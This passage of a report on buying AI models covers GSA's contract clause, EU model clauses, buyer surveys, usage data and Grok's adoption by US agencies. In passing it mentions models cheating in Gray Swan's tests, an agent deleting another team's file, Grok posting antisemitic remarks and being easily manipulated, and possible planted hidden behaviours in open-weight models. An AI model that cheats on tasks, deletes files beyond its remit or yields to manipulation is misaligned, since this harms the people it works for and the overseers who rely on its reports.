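The March draft also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed or controlled. An American product built on a French or Chinese open-weight model would have been ineligible. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the government's neutrality principles in M-26-04 would have owed the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service, with no upper limit.

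The draft was less rigid than it looked, because the agency and the contractor could agree in an individual order to revise the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals. They could not revise the ban on foreign AI or the government's right to run its own tests.

### What industry objected to

Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA released the draft on March 6 as part of a routine update to its main contracts and gave companies only two weeks, until March 20, to comment. GSA later extended the deadline to April 3. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists the main complaints: the draft covered too much, gave the government an unlimited licence, barred even foreign open-source data and research, and bypassed formal rulemaking.

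GSA made substantial concessions in the June draft, including limiting the clause to large language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes new protection for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs, and a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence and a move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

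But the June draft reached further down the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that contractors would have had to pass the draft's duties on to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies with no government contract. This requirement provoked the most serious argument of the summer, in more than 75 comments described in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

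Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open-weight model could not carry out duties to protect government data, because it may never receive any and may not know that an agency uses its model. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause limited to developers because companies that only provide a service built on a model would probably be unable to comply.

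Each complaint is reasonable alone. But if GSA had accepted all of them, an agency that bought a product built on an open-weight model could have had nobody responsible for how the model behaved, because the developer never saw the data and the vendor didn't train the model.

In the final text, GSA tied the duties to the handling of government data, as Nvidia had suggested. A contractor now has to pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run a language model processing government data under the contract. The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause but only has to use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors.

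This works well for confidentiality, since a company that never receives a prompt can't leak it, but less well for the model's behaviour. A developer that publishes its model's weights and has no other role in the contract has no obligations to the agency, even though it had the most influence on how readily the model guesses or helps with a cyberattack. The contractor therefore has to rely on its own tests and filters.

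### The final text

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI supplied to the government or used in performing a contract | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Limits on foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
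| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for them | Duties passed to them by role | Duties passed to those that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its rules that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking is complete. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools as well as models sold on their own. That seems to include an assistant inside an office suite, which some other federal rules exempt. The clause does not apply if a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems. Where it applies, it overrides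 conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking.

A contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. The March draft applied the 72-hour limit to security incidents and also required daily updates until the contractor had resolved them.

The contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails, or makes the answers less truthful or the model less capable. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so this is not advance warning. The benefits office would send about 2,300 letters a week. If the change raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, about 23 letters a week would be wrong instead of two. If the contractor took three weeks to notice the change and then used its full seven days, about 93 letters would be wrong. The office's own monthly check of live letters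 might well catch the problem first.

A planned replacement comes with more notice. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor alongside the current model for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. Certifying a new model against the office's 0.2% cap takes about 125 hours of grading. One person could finish that in 30 days by grading for roughly six hours per working day. Finishing in 15 days would take about 12 hours of grading per working day, so the office would need two people and a test set ready on the first morning.

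The shorter period for minor versions makes sense only if they bring smaller risks, and they don't always. The update from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, made the model worse at questions about software. A buyer that copies the clause should ask for 30 days for both major and minor versions.

When another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor must only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. The agency would therefore get about 54 days' notice if the developer gave 61, and possibly none if the developer gave a week.

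### Testing, suspending and leaving

The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the product as its employees use it, for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. A buyer with ordinary API access can already do this by sending test cases and paying for the generated text. The right matters more when the model is built into other software, because there may be no practical way to send an office assistant 1,500 test letters. Zava advises trying the testing method during the pilot, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the purchased service behaves.

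For agents, the contractor must also provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which sources it retrieved and which model handled a request. GSA warns that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning. The summary could still help an agency discover, for example, that an agent freed up disk space by deleting another team's file.

The government may suspend use of a model at any time. On this point the final text is tougher on vendors than GSA's June proposal, which allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The broader right lets an agency act when it suspects harm but can't yet prove it, though an agency could also use it for other reasons. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who considers the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts but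 thinks an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries about the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what that means.

If a vendor and a buyer agree in advance on which results would justify suspension, the vendor can reduce this danger and the buyer can make its threats more credible. GSA's clause does not specify those results. It sets no maximum error rate, so each agency has to supply one.

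If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor pays towards the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the limit is $500,000, so an agency that spends $800,000 on removing the system bears the other $300,000. The cap makes a contractor's exposure predictable, which matters to small companies, but a department that depends heavily on one product will pay part of the cost of the vendor's failure.

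Tests can do least to replace the clause's terms on control of data. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including copies in customized model weights, search indexes and caches, and document the deletion. An agency can't inspect the vendor's servers to check, so the contract gives it a written statement that it can sue over if the statement proves false. Zava suggests asking to see the format of the deletion record before signing, in case it lists only the uploaded files.

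### Foreign control and open weights

Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass the rules on origin and foreign control down to ordinary open-source components or to fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data anyone can inspect. Will notes that this exception does not cover open-weight models, whose training code and data stay private. Most of the leading downloadable models are open-weight, including Moonshot's Kimi.

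The distinction has some logic, because outsiders who can read the training data have a better chance of finding out whether someone planted a hidden behaviour, while the weights alone are very hard to interpret. In July 2026, more than 230 companies argued, in a letter Nvidia submitted to GSA, that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

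But a model's country of origin is a poor guide to most of the failures buyers can measure. The models that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were both American. Foreign-control rules address a government's fear of sabotage or pressure on the developer. An agency that applies them still has to compare the remaining models for accuracy and safety.

### The European clauses

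European public buyers can use the EU model contractual AI clauses, a template that a network of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The template has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Both are voluntary, and a buyer attaches the version it uses to its main contract.

The full version follows the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, govern its training data, keep records, allow human oversight and submit to audits. The parties list the required accuracy levels in an annex. This is the main advantage over GSA's clause, because the levels become part of the contract and the supplier is in breach if the model misses them. The supplier must also help the buyer explain individual results to the people affected.

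The template is weaker on money and continuity. It leaves liability, payment and intellectual property to the main contract, so a city that adopts it without further negotiation could end up with detailed vendor duties but the vendor's usual cap on damages. It also assumes the supplier knows how the system was built, which many vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study do not, because they build on someone else's model.

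Even so, European buyers have a good reason to use the full version now. The EU has postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems, but buyers can still require suppliers to accept similar duties by contract in the meantime.

### When a model disappears

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). No customer could have predicted this through testing, because the cause was a government decision.

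At 10,000 letters a month, the benefits office would have had about 6,300 letters to send in those 19 days. Its contract would have offered limited help, because commercial contracts usually excuse a company from doing what the law forbids, and a promise of "reasonable efforts" to provide a successor can't override an export control. If the office paid by consumption, it would have stopped paying, but it would still have had to send the letters.

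Contract terms can limit the damage in such a case. If a contract sets a minimum spend, it should suspend that minimum while the model is unavailable. Customers also need to be able to take their instructions, files and records elsewhere. The March draft of GSA's clause required exports to be in open formats and complete enough for the government to rebuild its data in another system.

A backup model offers more protection, provided the buyer has already tested it on the same cases, written instructions for it and obtained legal clearance to send it the data. An older model from the same developer would have been enough in June, when the order covered only the two newest. A model from another developer also protects the buyer if the first company fails entirely. An open-weight model on the buyer's own machines is even harder for anyone to switch off, although it may be less capable. The office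 could send 1% of its letters, about 100 a month, through the backup model so that staff would notice if it stopped working well.

A small office that can't afford this could plan to have staff write the urgent letters by hand and let the others wait. It should also try that for a day, because people who have stopped drafting letters may be slower at it than their manager expects. The right to suspend an unsafe model is also of little use without a working alternative, since the office could not do its job once the model was suspended.

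### Can a contract replace the evidence?

There is a serious argument that buyers should rely less on tests and more on contracts that make the vendor pay for errors, because the vendor usually knows more about its product than the buyer can learn in a trial. Suppose a vendor offers to pay $1,000 for every wrong letter. At 10,000 letters a month, this would cost the vendor $10,000 a month if its error rate is 0.1% and $100,000 if the rate is 1%. A vendor that knows its product is unreliable would have to charge far more or decline. The buyer could therefore learn something about reliability from the offers it receives, and the vendor it chooses would have a reason to keep improving the product.

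This argument works well for mistakes that are frequent, inexpensive and easy to count. It still requires evidence, because the parties have to agree on what counts as a wrong letter and somebody has to find the wrong ones. If staff catch only half of them, the vendor pays half of what it should. The large developers' standard terms contain no such offer. The developers might reasonably answer that they can't price a risk that depends so heavily on what each customer does with the model.

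The argument is much weaker for rare disasters. If liability is capped at $20,000, a vendor liable for a $10,000 loss pays all of it, but a vendor liable for a $5 million loss pays only 0.4%. The contract therefore covers losses the buyer could have absorbed but leaves it with nearly all of a loss that could ruin it. Compensation also can't undo some harms. If a wrong letter stops a family's housing payments and the family loses its home, any payment from the vendor goes to the benefits office, and the family may never receive any of it.

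Small vendors often can't get the developer to back the promises they make to customers. For example, a company might pay a developer $50,000 a year for access to a model and promise to cover a city's losses up to $5 million. If the model causes a $5 million loss, the company can recover at most about $50,000 from the developer under the usual liability cap and must pay the rest itself. A company with a few employees would probably go bankrupt before paying it. A city that relies on such a promise should ask for proof of insurance and check that the policy doesn't exclude AI. Demanding unlimited liability instead would mostly drive away careful small vendors, since reckless ones have little to lose by signing.

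## What buyers say and what usage data show

Tests, certificates and contract terms reduce risk only if they change what buyers choose. Researchers can ask buyers what they considered (stated preferences) or infer what they value from what they pay for (revealed preferences). Buyers may give more responsible reasons than the ones they acted on. Purchases are harder to fake, but researchers have to infer the reasons for them.

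### Scores that rule models out

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All 19 used benchmark scores to compare models. For the academics, a better score was often enough, and one interviewee said a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product and policy staff mostly found scores inadequate for serious decisions, because the test questions had little to do with what their users did. One software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

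Many of them were building their own tests, though even these were often inadequate. One company's chief technology officer knew of no benchmark for the kind of data its customers cared about, so its staff judged the outputs by hand.

Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project, while a good result did not guarantee that anyone would use the model. This is similar to a minimum requirement, except that the interviewees usually compared a model with an earlier version or a competitor instead of a fixed limit, so a group of equally dangerous models could all pass.

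Interviewees who worked on safety wanted a fixed limit on risk and struggled to find one. A policy researcher said that comparing two models' risks is feasible, but measuring one model's absolute risk is much harder because benchmarks don't reflect how people use models. A scientist on a product team couldn't use public safety benchmarks because his company had its own definition of safety.

Few of the 19 interviewees were buyers in the ordinary sense. Several were deciding whether to release or improve a model of their own, and the product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist. The interviews are good evidence of how professionals read scores, but they can't show how often a score changes a purchase.

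*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026), a study by the city of Amsterdam, reports interviews with 18 city employees about how they select language models. Even technical staff found public leaderboards confusing and couldn't connect a score to their own project. They also said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even if another would do the job about as well and fit the city's values better. Buyers may likewise ignore an unfamiliar safety score or follow it too closely, which limits how reliably publishing such scores can influence their choices.

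Amsterdam responded with a public overview of more than 30 models. The overview rates models from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy and honesty and uses icons for bias. It is much easier to read than a leaderboard, but its ratings, like AILuminate's grades, don't show whether a model meets a buyer's cap.

Many teams don't run a formal trial. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on other companies' models. Their evaluation methods ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organized evaluation. Some teams collected results but couldn't act on them because they didn't know whether a failure came from their instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the model itself. A team in that position can't tell whether a different model would help. The paper also cites research by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, which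 found that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products.

Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models. Their defence is fair for qualities that nobody can score well automatically, such as whether a child will enjoy a story, but poor for rare failures. Someone who tries 20 typical prompts and sees nothing wrong has shown only that the failure rate is probably below about 14%.

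### What executives tell surveyors

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveys large companies every year about the models they buy. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models.

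When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% of buyers preferred it, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler procurement. Over a third preferred closed models to open ones because closed models were improving quickly, the buyers lacked AI staff of their own, and they were concerned about data security.

Andreessen Horowitz gains if readers believe that OpenAI leads the market, and it discloses this interest. It compared the vendor shares with data from a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, which gave broadly similar figures, but the panel data don't support the reasons executives gave for their choices. The firm that ran the survey picked executives from its own database instead of sampling at random, and the results may over-represent companies that are advanced in using AI. Even with a random sample of 100, the 65% figure would have a margin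 of error of about nine points.

None of these reasons is clearly about how a model behaves. Data security concerns who can see the customer's files, and a vendor can protect those files while selling a model that gives false appeal deadlines. "Trust" is vaguer, because an executive might trust a supplier to provide safe answers or just to be in business in five years.

Independent surveys that rank safety against price, quality and privacy seem to be scarce. One of the closest examples is from Amsterdam, though it covers a single organization. In March 2025, seven of the nine experts on the city's advisory board rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave the top score to inclusion and five to factual accuracy, while cost averaged 3.7. "Safety" was also on the list, but respondents could take it to mean protecting residents' data, preventing harmful answers, or both.

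The city did not make safety one of its six main criteria, which are energy use, social bias, factual accuracy, honesty, openness about training data, and cost. The board considered the handling of violent or harmful language less urgent. The criteria still cover some risks of model behaviour, since bias, accuracy and honesty all concern the answers residents might receive. The board added honesty after its members agreed that they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was open about its limits.

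The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered similar questions had different priorities. They put quality and factual accuracy first by a large margin and gave much lower scores to inclusion and energy use. Samson and colleagues suggest that users may not yet know about the wider risks. Users may also be giving priority to the failures that waste their own time. Either way, the results of a survey on what the city wants would depend on who answered it.

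Surveys can also underestimate the importance of safety because they tend to ask why buyers chose a model. Suppose a security team rejects two of five models as unsafe, and a committee then picks the cheapest of the other three. If a surveyor asks the committee for its reasons, it will say price, and the survey will miss the safety rejections. A better survey would ask which models the organization rejected, who rejected them and on what evidence.

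### What customers pay for

Usage records avoid the problem of buyers giving answers that make them look good. Most public usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and vendors usually charge per million tokens.

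Demirer and colleagues combined these records with data on companies that use Azure, Microsoft's cloud. (A 2026 journal version, by Demirer and colleagues, uses only the OpenRouter data.) To compare prices fairly, they matched models to an index from Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities. In simplified form, they then estimated

ln(price) = a + b × intelligence + c × open + other characteristics,

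where "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. Their estimates of c run from −2.46 to −1.91, depending on which other characteristics they include. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the price, a value of −2 means that an open-weight model costs e⁻², or about 13.5%, as much as a closed model with the same score. The full range of estimates implies that open-weight models are 85% to 91% cheaper.

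Despite this discount, most usage in 2025 went to closed models. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30%, but its detailed results show the share going from about 25% in January to 45% in August and back to 25% in December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by people at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace. It found that open-weight models averaged about 27% of tokens over the year to November and reached roughly a third by the end of that period.

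Those figures are out of date. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in June 2026 that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. According to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report, the seven most used models on OpenRouter all have open weights.

Spending has shifted much less than usage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so its customers were paying about seven times as much per token as everyone else. Which models buyers seem to prefer therefore depends on whether one measures tokens or dollars, and neither measures how many buyers chose each model. One company running agents continuously can use more tokens than a thousand offices drafting letters, so the jump in open-weight usage doesn't mean that most organizations switched.

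OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most are app developers, many at young companies. In late 2025 nearly half of the tokens went to programming and about 15% to role-play, in which a model acts as a fictional character. A hospital or a benefits office is more likely to buy a model through a cloud provider or as part of existing software, so these records are weak evidence about cautious buyers.

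The Azure data probably cover more established companies but a smaller choice of models, most of them OpenAI's. In these data, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their usage on one. By contrast, 81% of the executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey said their companies had three or more model families in testing or production.

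These results don't necessarily conflict, because the survey covered every vendor and counted tests, while the Azure records cover one vendor and stop in June 2025. But they suggest that a model an executive lists as in use may be used very little, and that an organization with three models may never have compared them seriously.

Price matters when customers choose between hosts of the same open-weight model. A host that charges 10% more gets about 11% fewer tokens, although OpenRouter's automatic routing causes some of this difference. Across different models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This comparison is less informative because better models tend to cost more, and their quality offsets the effect of the higher price.

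Buyers also don't clearly spend more when the stakes are higher. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal work, so they don't seem to pay extra for caution wherever mistakes are serious. For legal work, customers may use a cheap model to sort long documents and have a lawyer read whatever it finds. Nobody can tell how much risk the cheap model posed without seeing the text and knowing what safeguards the customer had.

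### Four explanations for one premium

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why customers passed up such large discounts. The intelligence index may miss important differences in quality, or customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer support. The second explanation combines several motives, only some of which relate to safety.

It can be hard to tell why buyers prefer one model to another. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, had a stronger brand or worked more smoothly with coding tools. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini,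 because OpenRouter at first offered only a free trial version of it that limited how much each customer could use.

| Explanation | Why the buyer pays more | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured quality | The model does the buyer's own work better | Blind trials on that work |
| Trust | The buyer expects fewer harmful failures, or a more dependable supplier | Changes in demand after news about safety alone |
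| Compliance | A law, contract or internal rule excludes the cheaper model | Records of rejected models |
| Habit | Switching takes time, or nobody has considered it | Choices by new customers with nothing to switch from |

There is some evidence that customers stay with a model or developer out of habit. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its usage rose almost exactly as fast as usage of the previous version fell, while GPT-4o and Gemini barely lost any. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes this as the usual pattern and reports that new models rarely draw demand from rival developers' customers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the customers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. They argue that early customers build their software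 around the first model that solves their problem. But usage records can't show whether customers stay out of inertia or because the model is still the best.

A purchase reflects the total value a buyer places on a model, so it doesn't show how much of that value comes from safety. Suppose a customer pays $2 per million tokens for a closed model when an open-weight one with the same score costs $0.20. If the customer knew about both and was free to choose, it must have valued the closed model at least $1.80 more per million tokens. The customer would have made the same purchase whether that $1.80 came entirely from better answers or from $1 of better answers and $0.80 of reassurance about safety.

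If a rule excluded the cheaper model, we can't infer what the buyer prefers, even from the $1.80. We also can't infer that an office worker prefers Claude if they use it because Microsoft switched it on.

A large percentage discount may also be a small amount of money. If each of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly letters takes 3,000 tokens, the office uses 30 million tokens a month. At those prices, it would pay $60 for the closed model and $6 for the open-weight one. The $54 monthly saving would hardly cover an hour of legal advice on the new contract, let alone the 125 hours needed to certify another model. The office could therefore reasonably refuse a 90% discount even if it had no view on which model is safer.

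None of these studies measures safety. Demirer and colleagues relate usage to price, speed, maximum input length, and an intelligence index whose eight tests all measure ability. Aubakirova and colleagues had records of each request's timing, size, cost and general subject, but not its text, so they couldn't see whether an answer did any harm. They attribute the heavy use of some expensive models partly to trust, which may be right, but they didn't ask the customers.

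The method can hide the effect of safety on demand even when hosts' safety measures differ. To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate gives each combination of model and host its own constant, which absorbs any fixed feature of that combination. If one host always filters dangerous requests and another never does, the constant also absorbs any demand the filter attracts. The researchers also collected hosts' policies on keeping customer data, and a future study could test whether customers pay for stricter ones.

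Adding published safety scores to the usage data would be of limited help. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models cheated much more often than Anthropic's latest, but customers who pay more for Claude might be paying for less cheating, for the brand, or for the greater ability that usually comes with both. Gray Swan also launched its tracker only in December 2026, so the rise of open-weight models earlier that year is not evidence that customers knew these cheating rates and accepted them.

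### Experiments with safety information

An experiment could separate these motives by changing only what buyers know about safety. No published experiment appears to have done this with real buyers and recorded what they bought, although researchers have tried parts of this design.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a task such as writing broadcast subtitles. Participants first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about a real incident and a report on the models' risks, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice with different models, once with the risk sections of the original model cards and once with a clearer, software-generated report.

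Most people changed their choice of model. Among developers, 82% switched after the new report and 76% after the original cards; among designers, 70% and 62% did. The gap between the two formats is about two developers and three designers, so it is weak evidence that the format mattered. The high rates in both conditions are more striking, and suggest that people who choose a model from a short description don't hold their choice very firmly.

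The study can't show whether risk information leads people to safer models, because the researchers paired models with similar strengths and risks. It also had no comparison group that reconsidered without reading a report, so some participants may have switched just because the researchers invited them to. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary employer. But developers and designers explained their choices better after reading the new report, and developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about risks in either format.

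*What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports a field experiment on whether documentation affects downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared their downloads with those of similar models. In the second of two batches, downloads rose significantly more for the models with new cards. The first batch showed no significant effect, possibly because its cards went up around Thanksgiving. The cards averaged about 600 words and covered much more than safety, so people may have downloaded the models because they now knew how to use them, not because they were more careful about risk.

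Researchers could adapt the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between products with randomly assigned features. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used this method with job applicants. Each respondent made eight choices between two hiring systems that differed in six ways, including whether a human made the final decision. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

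For model buyers, the respondents would be people who can approve or stop a purchase. Each would choose between two offers that vary in price, usefulness, failure rate, data policy and developer. The effect of a 1% failure rate compared with 4% would be

P(chosen | 1%) − P(chosen | 4%).

Random assignment gives the two groups of offers the same mix of prices and brands on average, which the market does not. Suppose buyers pick offers with a 1% failure rate 60% of the time and offers with a 4% rate 40% of the time, a difference of 20 points. If raising an offer's price by 10% makes buyers pick it 5 points less often, they would pay about 40% more for the lower failure rate, assuming each further 10% increase has the same effect. The design should also let buyers reject both offers, because some buyers may have a limit that neither offer meets.

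Buyers probably seem more cautious in questionnaires than they are, because their answers don't commit them to buying anything. To study real purchases, a cloud provider could show safety scores beside the prices in its catalogue to a random half of its customers, then compare which models the two groups are paying for three months later. It should randomize by organization rather than by user, since colleagues talk to each other. A third group could see an unrelated rating, such as energy use, to check whether any new number has the same effect. All the scores would have to be real, and the provider should still warn everyone about a serious danger.

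If half of organizations normally choose the safer of two models, the experiment would need about 1,560 organizations in each group to detect a rise to 55% with 80% power. Only a big marketplace or cloud provider has that many customers, and it would have to accept the risk of finding that safety scores reduce sales of its most profitable models.

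## Three purchases in which safety findings were known

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from purchases where outsiders can see both what the buyer knew about a model's risks and what the buyer did. Such cases are rare because organizations seldom publish either. Court papers, contracts and leaks show a good deal about three of them: the US government's adoption of Grok, the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the use of Chinese open-weight models despite official tests and bans.

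### Grok in the US government

Some US officials had doubts about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, before any agency bought it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, reviewed several language models in November 2024. It found security concerns in Grok that it didn't find in other models, including Claude, and this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office had also declined to pursue Grok. Officials were concerned that its training data was hard to trace, that its guardrails were weak, and that xAI had done too little red teaming. All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the NSA's review is classified.

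Some officials apparently used Grok without waiting for a purchase. Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, from May 2025, reports that DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Musk, was analysing government data with a customized version. Two of its sources said that DOGE staff had also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, which the department had not approved. The department denied this, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, saying DOGE had not pushed any employees to use particular tools.

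Meanwhile, GSA was preparing a formal agreement. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes a meeting between GSA and xAI on June 4, 2025, and a service agreement on a reseller's website with the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a code update. Wired then reported that a GSA deal with xAI, similar to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen through. Two of its sources believed the posts were the reason.

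GSA launched USAi, its platform for trying out models, in August without Grok. GSA did not confirm Wired's account. It said it was still evaluating models and that a model's absence was not a final decision. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had said that a safety team would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board.

The posts are the most likely reason for the retreat, but another possible reason is that Musk had recently clashed with President Trump, which may have made officials reluctant to sign a prominent deal with his company. Not all of the government retreated. In the same month as the posts, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same scale as its contracts with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

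On September 25, 2025, GSA announced an agreement with xAI after all. Any federal agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, and xAI's engineers would help set them up. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year. GSA's announcement emphasized the low price and faster adoption, and gave no safety test results.

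Grok was still not available on USAi in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal. A GSA team had sent senior officials a report which found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement from Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants the government to stop using Grok, says officials warned that the model was overly compliant and susceptible to manipulation. GSA staff had added xAI's logo to USAi as instructed, but the site still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

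GSA could defend treating the two routes differently. On USAi, GSA itself gives federal employees access to a model, while the 42-cent agreement only sets a price and leaves each agency to decide whether the model is suitable. The report's finding also concerned "unguarded" versions, to which an agency could add filters. However, an agency that saw Grok in a GSA agreement might reasonably have assumed that GSA was satisfied with its safety. The team had also sent its report to GSA's leaders. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, told the newspaper that GSA had evaluated Grok rigorously, followed its procedures and decided to "keep it on schedule", apparently meaning on its list of pre-negotiated contracts.

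At least one agency started using Grok before finishing its checks. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that the Energy Department was piloting Grok to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. The department's inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as in progress. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, considers this contrary to the government's rules, but it may not be, because the strictest testing rules cover only high-impact uses and allow exemptions for small pilots.

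The Pentagon went further in the last week of February 2026, when it agreed to allow Grok in classified systems. Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which quotes the Journal's report, places the agencies' warnings before that decision. The Pentagon's responsible AI team had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. The team's head, Matthew Johnson, resigned about two weeks before the report appeared, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. xAI and Musk did not respond to the newspaper.

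The contract terms explain the decision better than Grok's quality does. Officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, but Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist, did not consider Grok and Claude equals in the capabilities the Pentagon needed. xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic had refused to agree to this for Claude. Google and OpenAI were not yet approved for classified work. The Pentagon was days away from threatening to cut off Anthropic, so it had good reason to want a substitute without restrictions.

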